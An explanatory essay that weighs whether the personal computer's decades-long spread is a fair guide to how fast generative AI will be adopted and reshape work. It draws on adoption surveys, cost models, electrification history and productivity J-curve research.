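# Is the slow spread of the personal computer a poor guide to AI adoption?

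## The argument, the PC's history and the terms used

The personal computer, or PC, is a computer small and cheap enough for one person to keep on a desk. Companies began selling ready-made PCs in 1977, and IBM joined them in 1981, but most American homes didn't have one until roughly twenty years later. Economists, central bankers and technology companies now use that history to estimate how fast generative AI will spread. Generative AI means systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce text, code or images in response to requests in ordinary language. Some conclude from the PC's history that useful technologies take decades to spread and that AI will too. Others think the comparison is misleading.

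People who reject the PC's timetable as a guide to AI adoption argue that the PC spread slowly because of conditions that no longer hold. It had little software at first, it cost a great deal, and people had to learn how to operate it. They say generative AI faces none of these obstacles to the same degree, because it runs on phones and laptops that people already own, the basic version is free, and anyone who can type or speak a request can use it.

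Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) make a short version of the argument in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. They wrote it for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, so they have a stake in the answer. They attribute the speed of AI's uptake to its usefulness, the digital infrastructure already in place, and people's ability to use it without specialised training. The PC is one of the cases they contrast with AI.

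Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, offered much the same explanation more cautiously. The economists surveyed Americans about AI, using questions modelled on ones the Census Bureau first asked about computers in 1984, and found that AI use outside work had spread faster than PC use had. They wrote that this "could be due to differences in cost and user-friendliness". A computer meant buying expensive hardware and the internet meant a modem and a contract with a provider, whereas ChatGPT is free or cheap and requires no technical expertise. Their surveys measured who uses AI and how much, not why, so evidence for the causal part of the argument has to come from the history of the PC itself.

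### Used sooner, or felt sooner

People draw two conclusions from this argument, often together. One is that people will use AI sooner than they used the PC. The other is that AI will change work sooner than the PC did, with firms reorganising, jobs changing and output rising.

The trade press tends to move from claims about rapid adoption to claims about rapid change. *Gen AI*, an article in the payments publication PYMNTS, claims that every earlier technology had to solve several problems at once before anybody could embrace it, and concludes that AI will bring rapid change whether or not businesses are ready. Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, made a similar but more careful argument in *Innovation at the Speed of AI* (2025). He said that PCs were widespread within 20 years, the internet within 12 and smartphones within six, and that AI is moving faster still. He inferred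 that "both the disruptions and the benefits will arrive sooner", but admitted that no one really knows whether the transition for workers will speed up too.

Waller sounded different a few months later, when he discussed the Federal Reserve's own use of AI. Banking Dive quoted him as saying, "The technology isn't the hard part anymore; change management is." He then distinguished three things that his earlier speech had conflated: how quickly people adopt the tools, how deeply they build them into daily work, and whether any results follow.

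The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept most of what the argument says about access. A new AI capability can reach hundreds of millions of people almost at once, whereas PC buyers waited years for prices to fall. Yet in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they judge that removing this one bottleneck "probably made diffusion slightly faster", and no more than that, because habits and organisations still change slowly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has a commercial interest in promising fast adoption, but according to Wright (2026), in *Sam Altman Admits It's Going to Take a Long Time*, he now concedes that changing people's behaviour "is much harder than the tech nerds realize".

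*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, finds that the data did not settle the question as of April 2026. Fast uptake of AI suggests that the barriers to adoption are lower than they used to be. The lack of any visible effect on the whole economy is consistent with slow integration, but it is equally consistent with the early part of a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity stalls while firms invest in new ways of working and rises afterwards.

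### A spreadsheet in an accounts office

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word, usually "adoption", for several things. The example of an accounts office getting its first spreadsheet program is enough to distinguish them.

The PC is a *general-purpose technology*, meaning one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea in 1995. Michael Barr, another Federal Reserve governor, lists the steam engine, electricity and the PC as examples. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), he describes AI as increasingly likely to join them. The spreadsheet is one of the inventions the PC prompted. Until somebody thought of it and wrote it, the PC was of little use to accountants.

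*Deployment* means making a capability available to users. In the accounts office, it is complete once the program is installed and any clerk may open it. For AI, deployment can be as simple as adding a feature to a chatbot overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish two earlier steps in their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, and innovation is the use of those methods to make products.

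*Adoption* is the decision of a person or firm to use the technology. A clerk who totals one column in a spreadsheet has adopted it. Surveys use a similarly low threshold. In 1984 the Census Bureau asked, "Do you [directly] use a computer for your job?" and allowed only yes or no, so a clerk who opened the program once a month gave the same answer as one who used it all day.

That question doesn't measure *depth of use*, which is how often, for how long and for which tasks adopters use the technology. Two clerks can both count as adopters even if one adds up petty cash while the other builds the annual budget and tests how higher rents would affect it. Bick and colleagues tried to measure depth of use for AI by asking people on how many days they had used it in the past week and for how long on those days. The gap between having a tool and using it can be very large. Narayanan and Kapoor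 report that almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than one user in a hundred was using them on any given day.

*Diffusion* is the whole process of a technology spreading and of work, firms and rules changing around it. It is well advanced in accounting when offices like this one have given up their paper ledgers, the month-end close takes two days instead of ten, auditors accept files, and the clerks who used to copy figures have moved to other work or left. None of this happens on the day the program arrives. As Narayanan and Kapoor put it, "Deployment is not diffusion." Adoption covers only how soon people use AI, so whether it will reshape work sooner than the PC did is a question about depth of use and diffusion.

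### Two chronologies

In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) use the same three stages to date the development of computing and AI: a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard.

The breakthrough for computing was the microprocessor, a whole processor on a single chip, in 1971. The first usable products were the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80, all in 1977. The IBM PC of 1981 became the standard. People controlled most of these machines by typing commands. Graphical interfaces, with windows, icons and a mouse, reached ordinary buyers with Apple's Macintosh in 1984 and caught on among users of IBM-compatible machines after Microsoft released Windows 3.0 in 1990. Most American homes had a PC by about 2000.

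Esposito and Zhang date the AI breakthrough to November 2012, with the image-recognition program AlexNet. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 followed in February 2019, and ChatGPT in November 2022. By 2026 companies were also selling agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on their own, but this does not show that ordinary offices used them widely. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's internal records of its business customers. Those customers increasingly had Codex, the company's programming agent, in the same package as ChatGPT, but ChatGPT still accounted for the overwhelming majority of their use up to March 2026.

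The PC and AI each took about six years to get from breakthrough to first product and about four more to reach a mass standard. The argument is only about what happens after that point.

Researchers differ on where to start counting. Bick and colleagues count from the mass-market launch, which for the PC means the IBM machine. It went on sale in August 1981 and sold more than a million units, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the St. Louis Fed's short summary of their research. Barr's speech misdates the IBM PC to 1984, the year of the first Census question about computers, which would take three years off the PC's age in any comparison. Esposito and Zhang start earlier, from the Apple II and GPT-2. The pairing is loose, since shops sold the Apple II to families while GPT-2 was a research model that few people outside the field ever ran.

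On either count, generative AI in late 2026 is about as old as the PC was in 1985. If AI followed the PC's timetable exactly, it would reach most American homes in the early 2040s. That looks far too slow as a forecast of when people start using AI, since Bick and colleagues found that nearly 40 percent of working-age adults already used it by late 2024. The timetable could still be a reasonable forecast of how long offices take to change.

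### The adoption condition

A simple inequality helps to keep track of what the argument claims. A user adopts a technology when

*B* > *E* + *S* + *L* + *R*

with every term an amount of money per year, and one-off costs spread over the years in which they are useful.

- *B* is the benefit, such as hours saved or better work, less the time people spend checking and correcting the results.
- *E* is equipment, chiefly the machine itself.
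- *S* is software. For AI this includes subscriptions and the inference cost, which is what it costs to run a trained model each time someone uses it.
- *L* is learning: courses, and the slow hours before people become competent.
- *R* is reorganisation, the cost of changing who does what, putting records into a usable form and living with the disruption in the meantime.

Esposito and Zhang's economic model uses a very similar condition. A producer hands a task to AI if and only if the full cost of an acceptable result is no higher than the cost of having a person do the work. The full cost covers computing, including failed attempts, and the hours people spend on review. The basic version of the model assumes that the firm already has everything it needs to run AI. Esposito and Zhang add that if the firm must first make a fixed investment in integration, the expected future savings must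 cover that too. The four costs above include that investment.

People rarely know *B* in advance. Drawing on his reading in technology studies, Vinsel (2026) writes in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that most people take up a new technology only when its usefulness is "obvious and well understood" and, if price is an issue, when prices have come down. Low costs therefore don't help much if nobody can tell what *B* is. Supporters of the argument can fairly reply that anyone can try a free chatbot, whereas an office had to buy a PC to find out whether it wanted one.

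In these terms, people who reject the PC comparison hold that *E*, *S* and *L* are close to zero for AI. They argue that users already own the equipment, that one cheap or free product handles many tasks without a wait for separate programs, and that plain language replaces training. They say much less about *R*, which matters a good deal.

In the accounts office example, using invented figures, equipment, software and learning cost $2,500 a year. If the clerks only add up columns in the spreadsheet and copy the totals into the old ledgers, the office gains $1,000 a year. If it rebuilds its whole month-end routine around the program, it gains $5,000, but reorganisation costs another $4,500. Neither plan covers its costs, so the office waits, as many did.

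If equipment, software and training now cost nothing, the office adopts the technology at once, because using it just to add up columns brings a net gain of $1,000. Rebuilding the routine would bring a net gain of only $500, so the office keeps its ledgers. Further price cuts cannot change this, because equipment, software and training already cost nothing under either plan. A survey would count the office as an adopter, even though its work would be almost unchanged.

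If reorganisation had cost $3,000, the office would still have waited at the old prices, because $5,500 of costs exceeds $5,000 of benefit. But it would have rebuilt its routine as soon as the other costs vanished. The inference that AI will reshape work sooner can therefore hold, provided that reorganising costs less than the extra benefit it brings, either because AI makes reorganisation cheap or because AI is good enough to make *B* very large.

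Appel and colleagues do not supply that premise. They say that firms need time to restructure before they get the best out of a new technology, and they expect AI to follow the older pattern on a shorter timeline. Their data on business customers suggest that *R* is large in some places, because a model doing complex work needs the right information from inside the firm, and collecting it may take costly investment in data and organisation. Barr also doubts that *L* is near zero. He says that workers will need retraining and that managers will have to work out good practice through experiments that cost money.

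## The view that AI spreads faster because people already own the equipment

In *Generally Faster* (2024), Andrew McAfee, a research scientist at MIT, makes the fullest case that AI won't need decades to spread. He starts with the slowness of earlier general-purpose technologies. An inventor patented an electric motor in the United States in 1837 and Edison's first power station opened in the early 1880s, yet electricity did little to raise productivity in American factories until the 1920s. McAfee blames two delays. Power companies had to build networks, and manufacturers needed years to realise that electricity made conveyor belts and assembly lines possible, and that these were worth rebuilding a factory for. He argues that AI skips most of the first delay, because the network and the devices already exist, and that it will shorten the second.

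McAfee wrote this as a visiting fellow at Google. McAfee (2026) mentions in a later essay, *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here*, that he and Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist with much the same view, founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. These ties are a reason to check which steps of the argument rest on evidence and which on expectation, though they don't make either man wrong.

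In the Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, David Deming, one of the three economists who surveyed Americans about AI, suggested that home computers and the internet act as "base layers" to which people can easily add something new. The PC had no such layer to build on. Deming called his explanation "informed speculation."

### Price, software and training

The simplest argument is about price. Bick and colleagues contrasted what buyers spent on a PC with a free or cheap chatbot, and McAfee likewise notes that many powerful applications cost nothing to anyone with an internet-connected device. AI companies spend heavily on data centres, but users don't have to buy that equipment. The economist David S. Evans, writing in PYMNTS soon after ChatGPT appeared, expected the computing cost of each use to "decline dramatically over time". Waller said in his October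 2025 speech that if innovation keeps driving down the cost of AI, he sees "few barriers" to its spread through the economy.

Employees can also start using a free product before their employers adopt it. Bick and colleagues suggest that low cost may explain why individuals have adopted AI ahead of firms. As a precedent, they quote Aaron Levie, head of the online storage company Box. He recalled that in the early 2010s, office workers who disliked their company's document software opened Box accounts in a web browser and used them at work, at first largely outside the IT department's control. McAfee cites a 2023 survey of 14,000 people in 14 countries in which 28 percent already used generative AI at work. More than half of those users had used tools their employer hadn't approved.

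On this view, one chatbot can draft a letter, summarise a contract and write a spreadsheet formula, so users needn't wait for three separate programs. Where a business does want a dedicated product, McAfee expects programmers to build it quickly, because modern software is made from modules with standard connections. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) add in *Machines of mind* that Microsoft and Google were already putting AI into the search engines and office suites that much of the white-collar workforce uses regularly. The Federal Reserve has since put AI into programs its legal, procurement and risk staff already use. Waller (2026) says in *Operationalizing AI at the Federal Reserve* that when AI sits inside familiar programs, "people don't have to change how they work to get value from it".

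Deming is less sure that the software has arrived. In 2024 he thought AI lacked a "killer app", a program so useful that people adopt the technology to get it, as many accountants adopted the PC to get the spreadsheet. He expected companies to spend the next five or ten years building such products. By early 2026 McAfee pointed to a strong candidate in programming, where people were using AI to write working code in languages they had never learned. Most occupations have no equally obvious candidate.

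As for training, McAfee's summary of how people use generative AI is "They just talk to it." Brynjolfsson made much the same point to Parikh in a January 2024 Financial Times interview, *This could be the best decade in history — or the worst*, saying "It is basically English." They mean that a beginner now gets something useful before any training, whereas a PC buyer often got it only afterwards. Both think skill still matters. McAfee concedes that proficiency takes time and practice, and Baily and colleagues, Brynjolfsson among them, write that the importance of training "cannot be overstated".

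Some evidence suggests that the skill barrier has fallen. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) compares 16 European countries at moments when similar shares of adults used each technology. The typical gap in use between people with high and low education was about half as wide for generative AI as for the internet. The paper also provides a check on the "base layers" idea, because it covers internet banking, which ran on a network that people already had. Banking's education gap was wider than the internet's in 12 of 15 countries when measured as a ratio, and the two gaps were indistinguishable in percentage points. So arriving after the network doesn't by itself make a service easy for less educated people. If AI is easier for them, the reason probably lies in AI itself, and plain language is an obvious candidate. In the United States, however, Bick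 and colleagues found that early AI users were better educated than other people in much the same way as early PC users.

### Improvements that arrive by themselves

A PC stayed roughly as capable as it was on the day of purchase. Getting a faster processor usually meant buying another machine, and getting a new version of a program meant buying more disks and spending an afternoon installing it on every computer. A chatbot runs on its provider's servers, so when the provider replaces the model with a better one, every user gets it on the laptop they already have.

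McAfee expects many improvements to "propagate globally as soon as they're released", and Appel and colleagues think that rapid improvement probably reinforces AI's other advantages. Waller cites rapid improvement as a reason for the Federal Reserve to get AI from vendors instead of building tools that become outdated. In the adoption condition, *B* keeps rising while *E* stays the same, whereas a PC owner had to pay *E* again to get a higher *B*. Buyers in the 1980s also had a good reason to wait, because next year's machine would be better and cheaper, but people gain nothing by waiting a year to open a free chatbot.

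This is a real difference from the PC, and probably the most underrated part of the case. But it guarantees only that the improvement is available. OpenAI's "thinking" models reached its users this way, and hardly anyone used them.

### What a lower cost does to adoption

A small calculation with invented figures shows how much the cost argument could explain. Suppose that people differ in what they would gain from a technology, and that they are spread evenly between those who would gain nothing and those who would gain $5,000 a year. Everyone whose benefit exceeds the total cost *C* adopts, so

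share adopting = 1 − *C* / 5,000

At a total cost of $4,000 a year, 20 percent adopt. Cut the cost to $500 and 90 percent do.

The same formula turns a difference in cost into a difference in speed. If the PC's yearly cost had fallen from $4,000 to $500 by $175 a year, adoption would have climbed by 3.5 percentage points a year, taking 20 years to go from 20 to 90 percent. People who reject the PC's timetable are in effect claiming that AI's yearly cost started at $500. This result also assumes that benefits are evenly spread. If half the population would gain less than $500 a year, adoption would stop at half.

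The larger difficulty is that *C* includes *R*, the cost of reorganisation, which a free chatbot doesn't remove. If *R* is $500 of the original $4,000, making equipment, software and learning free brings adoption to 90 percent. If *R* is $2,000, adoption reaches only 60 percent, and if it is $3,500, only 30 percent.

Like the accounts office, users can take up AI without reorganising anything. Suppose that this light use yields a fifth of the full benefit, that reorganisation costs $3,000, and that equipment, software and learning together cost $1,000. Nobody then chooses light use, because even the person with the most to gain would get back only the $1,000 it costs. The 20 percent whose full benefit exceeds the combined cost of $4,000 buy the technology and reorganise around it.

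If equipment, software and learning were free, everyone with anything to gain would use the technology at least lightly. Reorganising to get the other four-fifths of the benefit would still cost $3,000, so it would pay only for those whose full benefit exceeded $3,750.

| | Equipment, software and learning cost $1,000 | They cost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use it | 80% | 0% |
| Use it lightly | 0% | 75% |
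| Reorganise around it | 20% | 25% |

Adoption rises from 20 to 100 percent, while the share of people who have changed how they work rises by five percentage points. Chatterji and colleagues warn of the same gap in real firms, which must find valuable uses for AI, get staff to adopt them and fit AI into existing routines before production changes.

### Who goes on to predict faster change

Bick and colleagues claim only that AI was "used sooner". Barr, who is nearly as cautious, thinks adoption may be much faster than for earlier general-purpose technologies but finds its depth unclear. In February 2026 he judged that research so far fitted a scenario in which AI spreads perhaps "a bit faster" than they did. Baily and colleagues argue that AI's rollout may be quicker than in the past, and they forecast large gains but don't expect them immediately. They mention a Goldman Sachs report that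 assumed the full gains would take ten years to arrive.

McAfee goes further and expects AI's transformative effects to begin this decade. His best evidence comes from studies of particular jobs. In one, which Brynjolfsson co-wrote, customer service agents who used an AI assistant resolved 14 percent more issues per hour, and the gains began to appear within a month. Brynjolfsson concluded that companies can get many of the benefits without redesigning their processes, and that the dip in the productivity J-curve will be shorter or shallower than before. If he is right, *B* is large even when *R* is zero, and the calculation above is too pessimistic.

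But a call centre is a favourable case, because the agents kept the same job and answered the same sort of queries with better help. McAfee himself writes that the greatest benefits will come when people redesign whole organisations, and that this work was only just starting. He expects it to be quick by historical standards, but his argument for this is thin. Modular software helps companies build products faster, but managers still have to decide which department should give up which task.

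In 2024 Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, offered a more concrete reason, reported in Axios' *Why AI could boost the economy faster than past technologies*. New technologies usually replace dull tasks first, then help people with their remaining work, and only later create new kinds of jobs. Daly thought AI might be doing all three at once, which would make its adoption curve shorter and steeper. She described a company with more than 100,000 products, whose copywriters had a long backlog of product descriptions to write. An AI program took over the backlog, and the copywriters could spend more time working with the sales team. Reorganisation was presumably easy here because the program took on work that nobody had got round to. Two years later her emphasis had changed. In *The AI Moment?*, Daly (2026) wrote that "transformations take time" and called AI's effect on productivity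 uncertain.

In his October 2025 speech, Waller reached the strong conclusion with a different argument. He placed AI at the end of a historical series and said little about why it spreads quickly. Electricity was a curiosity for a few rich city dwellers in the 1880s, reached half of American homes by 1920 and 85 percent by 1945. He then gave his figures for PCs, the internet and smartphones, and said that adoption over the past 50 years had been twice as fast as before. The series is suggestive, but it has few points and no common endpoint, since he timed PCs until they were "widespread" and smartphones until they were "universal".

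He also said that "the disruptions come first; the benefits take time," and cited as an early sign of disruption a relative fall in employment of about 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI. He claims that both the disruptions and the benefits will still arrive sooner than in the past. That depends on organisations also adjusting faster, which adoption dates alone do not show.

Waller's account of the Federal Reserve four months later suggests how much an organization may have to adjust. The regional Reserve Banks already had the computers and gave every employee an AI tool. They still trained staff on paid time, required them to use AI and began writing AI use into performance goals. Waller said that "the biggest gains won't come from simply adding AI to existing processes."

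In 2026 McAfee again named speed of diffusion as a big difference between generative AI and its predecessors. But in the same essay he reports his colleague Daniel Rock's opinion that the AI probably now showing up in American productivity figures is the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to register. If Rock is right, software that companies could run on computers they already had still took about a decade to show up in the statistics. That would be much faster than the PC, but much slower than the months Brynjolfsson found in a call centre. The older systems aren't a clean test, though, because they needed specialists to run them.

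### Whether the PC was the right comparison to begin with

Some critics of Narayanan and Kapoor think the PC is the wrong comparison. Like AI, search engines, social media and smartphones used networks that other companies had built, and they spread within years. If AI belongs with them, its early speed needs no special explanation, and forecasters should not start from the PC, even if they adjust for cheap equipment. These critics also say that surveys of adults miss much of what is new about AI, including the AI that companies build into their own software.

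Waller's dates support them up to a point, since smartphones took less than a third as long as PCs. But smartphones are an awkward example for McAfee, because people had to buy a new and fairly expensive device and still did so quickly. Already owning the equipment therefore can't be a requirement for fast adoption. It may have helped that the smartphone replaced a phone people were already paying for.

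Online shopping is evidence against this view. It also ran on the internet, but Evans notes that it took 16 years from the launch of the commercial internet in 1995 to reach 5 percent of American retail sales. It didn't reach 10 percent until 2019. Part of the delay was because few households had internet access in 1995. Evans's figure is also hard to compare with the usual figures for search or smartphones, which count everyone who uses the product at all. A share of retail sales depends on how much of their shopping people have moved online, and on how far retailers have rebuilt their business to serve them. Although shoppers needed only a browser, retailers had to set up warehouses, delivery and a way to handle returns.

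The best comparison therefore depends on what is being forecast. Search and smartphones are better guides than the PC to how soon people will try AI. Online retail and the office PC are closer guides to how soon AI will change how an insurer or a hospital operates, because both required changes by the business as well as by its customers or staff.

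## The view that reorganising work was always the slow part

Narayanan and Kapoor think that when a powerful technology spreads, changing how people and businesses work takes the longest. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they forecast that AI will transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word isn't meant to belittle AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should therefore change anyone's mind about their view, but evidence that ordinary firms can reorganise quickly would count against it.

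In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that speeds up its own improvement by automating AI research. Even then, he expects no single laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work.

### Four stages, each with its own limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave an example of each stage, a way to measure it and some limits on its speed.

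| Stage | Example | Yardstick | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Products that can do a task, but not reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

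Adaptation is the slowest part. Narayanan gave an example in a 2025 interview with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. Thousands of companies now buy the same business software and change their routines to fit it. If AI could write complex software from a prompt, this would make no sense, and developers would instead work with each client to generate a program for one company or even one team. He expects this change to take decades and thinks it has "little to do with the rate of AI capability improvement".

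Some limits lie outside the firm. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious to everybody. Other limits come from safety concerns. *Lab vs. Life*, a review of the original essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, quotes the essay's example of a program for predicting sepsis. Epic, the company that made the program, found it accurate in its own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital with that experience has good reason to test the next product slowly.

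The later stages also slow the earlier ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero needed about three hours of play against itself to surpass every human at chess. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because engineers had to put each version on real roads to collect the data for the next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many useful kinds of AI to develop more like self-driving cars.

### Why they say "slightly faster"

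Narayanan and Kapoor's recollection of going online in the 1990s helps explain why they think easy access to AI saves so little time. At first the price of a PC put them off. As prices fell, they used the internet at work or at a friend's house, so they already had some training by the time they bought a PC and a dial-up connection. They used the connection little at first because it was slow and there were few websites, and they learned more as it improved.

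In other words, people were learning while they waited for prices to fall. Suppose PC prices took ten years to fall far enough, and people and offices needed 15 years to work out what to do with the machines. If the learning could start only after prices had fallen, the PC would have taken 25 years, and a technology with no price barrier would take 15. If both started together, the PC would have taken 15 years, and its successor would take 15 too. Much of the disagreement about the PC is about how far the two delays overlapped. A recollection can't establish the extent of the overlap, but it does show that removing a ten-year obstacle need not save ten years.

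Narayanan and Kapoor also offer an explanation for why AI's spread feels so fast. Slow deployment used to spare people from having to decide whether to use a new technology. In 1985, for example, people who couldn't afford a computer didn't have to justify not using one. Now a new capability reaches everyone at once, and each person has to keep deciding whether to use it while others warn them about being left behind. They think people usually decide against it. They admit that they first dismissed the feeling of speed as a cognitive bias.

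Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite evidence that people don't always use the AI available to them is how few use ChatGPT's "thinking" models. Narayanan, citing Sam Altman, told O'Reilly that even among paying users, fewer than 7 percent used them on a given day. He blames the time it takes people to learn new skills and change their workflows. But the guide also mentions that use rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically instead of making users pick from a menu. Users hadn't learned any new skills, so part of what looked like slow human habit was an awkward product, which a company can fix in one release. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that product design is one of their four stages, and they do call GPT-5 a success of that kind. Still, the figure is weaker evidence about human habits than they suggest.

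Their example from medicine is better. The American Medical Association reported that most doctors use AI, but its count includes software that transcribes dictated notes. About 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

In the best-known comparison with the PC, Bick and colleagues found that people took up generative AI at work as fast as they had taken up the PC, and faster once use at home is included. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this ignores hours of use and the price of a PC. Someone who spent thousands of dollars on a computer had shown far more commitment than someone who opens a free website, so counting users overstates AI's adoption relative to the PC's. Allowing for these differences, they think AI's adoption may have been much slower. McAfee uses the same difference in price to explain why AI spreads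 quickly. The two readings are compatible, because a low price brings in many users, including many with little commitment.

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor promised an in-depth analysis of the speed of diffusion, which doesn't appear to have come out by November 2026. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) lists the pace of AI diffusion among the matters that still need evidence. A plausible mechanism supports the claim that diffusion will be "slightly faster", but no estimate does.

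### What factories did with electric motors

The historical case for this view owes most to the economist Paul David. In 1990, when economists couldn't explain why computers had done so little for productivity, he pointed out in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that electricity had once presented the same puzzle.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling. Leather belts ran from the shaft down to the machines. Friction wasted power along the whole length, so owners packed machines close to the shaft and built factories with several floors. They gave the best places to the machines that needed the most power, regardless of the order of work. If the shaft stopped for repairs, every machine attached to it stopped too.

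Factory owners who turned to electricity often began with *group drive*, in which an electric motor turned a shorter shaft that drove a group of machines through belts as before. This saved some power, but the building and the work stayed much the same. Under *unit drive*, each machine got its own motor and the shafts disappeared. Managers could then place machines in the order the work passed through them. They could build on one floor, with lighter walls and cranes where the shafts had been, and stop one machine without stopping the others. Most of the gain came from this redesign, and a factory could have electricity for years without redesigning.

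In 1899, nearly two decades after Edison's first power station, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half only around 1920. David attributed roughly half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the growth in electric motors.

Habit was only part of the reason factories were slow to electrify. A factory built around steam still worked, and knocking it down to save on power rarely paid. Owners mostly waited until the old plant wore out or they needed a new one, and electricity also had to become cheaper. This makes electrification a looser fit for AI than people often assume, because an insurance office has no such plant to replace. Its nearest equivalents are old databases, contracts, approval rules and job descriptions, which can be just as hard to change but don't have to wear out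 first.

David himself warned against taking the parallel too far. He thought fitting computers to their users was a much subtler problem than wiring a factory. If plain language has solved that problem, AI has removed an obstacle that David thought electricity never faced.

### The productivity J-curve

The office that rebuilds its month-end routine is paying for something it will use for years, much like a machine. Accountants would record the machine as an investment, but they usually record the rebuilding as wages. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson worked out how this omission affects productivity statistics.

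Economists estimate productivity growth by taking the growth of output and subtracting whatever extra machines and extra hours of work can explain:

measured growth = *g*(output) − *a* × *g*(capital) − *b* × *g*(hours)

Here *g* means the yearly growth rate, and *a* and *b* are the shares of output that go to the owners of capital and to workers. If firms also build up new routines and skills that nobody records, two errors creep in. The statistics count the hours that staff spend on rebuilding but not what they build, which makes productivity look too low. Later they count the extra output but not the routines that helped to produce it, which makes productivity look too high. In simplified form:

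measured growth ≈ true growth − *v* × *g*(new unrecorded investment) + *u* × *g*(stock of past unrecorded investment)

The term *v* is the value of this year's unrecorded investment as a share of output, and *u* is what the accumulated stock earns, also as a share of output. With invented figures:

| | Early years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| True productivity growth | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| New unrecorded investment | 2% of output, growing 50% a year | 4% of output, no longer growing |
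| Effect on measured growth | −1.0 points | 0 |
| Earnings of the stock built so far | 1% of output, stock growing 50% a year | 6% of output, stock growing 10% a year |
| Effect on measured growth | +0.5 points | +0.6 points |
| Measured productivity growth | 0.5% | 1.6% |

The statistics show a slump and then a boom even though true productivity grows steadily. For computers, the unrecorded investment seems to have been large. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the unrecorded investment that went with hardware and software would put American productivity 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017.

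This is a good reason not to dismiss AI because productivity figures are flat. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that AI's effect on national productivity growth was still small. But a technology that never raises productivity would also show little effect in its early years, so a slump alone is poor evidence of a coming boom. Any boom may also be brief. The economist Paul Krugman calls electrification a good comparison for AI, but would give equal weight to the productivity boom that computers and the internet brought in the 1990s and 2000s, which faded disappointingly early.

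### What happened when American factories adopted AI

To see whether a dip leads to later gains, researchers have to track individual businesses over time. Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang, Zachary Kroff and Brynjolfsson did this in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), using Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021.

Factories that used AI became less productive at first, by 1.33 percentage points on average. This figure probably understates the loss, because firms that expect to benefit from AI are the most likely to adopt it. When McElheran and her co-authors corrected for this, the short-run loss came to about 60 percentage points. It is hard to believe that a typical factory lost that much, and such corrections are sensitive to their assumptions, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

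Their other findings make the dip easier to believe. Factories that adopted AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and shed workers, as one would expect of a business rebuilding its production line. Older businesses suffered most. About a third of the losses at older factories was associated with their dropping structured management practices, such as systematically tracking output against targets. Businesses that had adopted AI before 2017 and survived grew faster over time. Because that result leaves out the businesses that failed, it overstates the recovery a manager can count on when deciding whether to start.

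The study is strong evidence that reorganisation is expensive, but weaker evidence of how long generative AI will take. Industrial AI in those years meant systems such as cameras that inspect parts and programs that predict breakdowns, which factories had to connect to physical machinery. Nobody could try these systems for free on a phone, as people can with generative AI. Brynjolfsson found that a call centre gained within months, but this doesn't contradict the factory results, because the call centre barely reorganised.

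Barr cited both David and the factory study in his February 2026 speech. In the Census Bureau's December 2025 survey, 17 percent of American businesses used AI, as did about 30 percent of those with more than 250 employees. Barr accepts that adoption has been fast, but he expects effective use to require "fundamental changes in business practices and organization", and notes that most of the firms in a McKinsey survey were still experimenting or running pilots. A later survey of workers is consistent with his doubts about the depth of adoption. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow", because in most occupations where people use AI, fewer than half of the workers do.

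Barr also warns that the rise in the J-curve will never come if enough businesses give up during the dip, a risk the curve's shape tends to hide. Businesses that see no quick improvement may lose interest, and some have already abandoned their trials.

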